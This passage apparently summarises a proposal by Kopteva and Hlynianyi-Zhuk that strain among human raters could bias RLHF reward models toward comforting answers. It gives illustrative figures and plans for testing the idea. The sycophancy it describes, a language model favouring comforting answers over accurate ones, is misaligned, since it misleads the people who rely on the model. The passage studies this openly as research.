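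A small shift in raters' choices could survive averaging. Suppose that strain affects a fifth of all comparisons and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer in those comparisons from 50% to 65%. The overall chance is then 53%, however many raters take part, and the reward model gives comforting answers an advantage of about 0.12. Training the language model on these scores can magnify the effect. With a weak penalty of 0.1 for departing from the original model, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3. The same arithmetic applies to optimism or duration neglect if many raters share it.

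Raters who work under the same conditions may also shift their judgements in the same direction. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so a developer who treated all 1,000 as independent would be far too confident.

These figures are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, a related job. They plan a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three versions of a publicly available language model and measure how comforting the answers are. The pilot would test whether their measures are reliable, but could not show that raters' strain caused any difference.

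Testing the hypothesis requires records of who rated what and when, which AI companies rarely publish. The hypothesis would gain support if raters' preferences drifted within a session in ways that changes in topic, model and instructions didn't explain, and stable preferences would weaken it.
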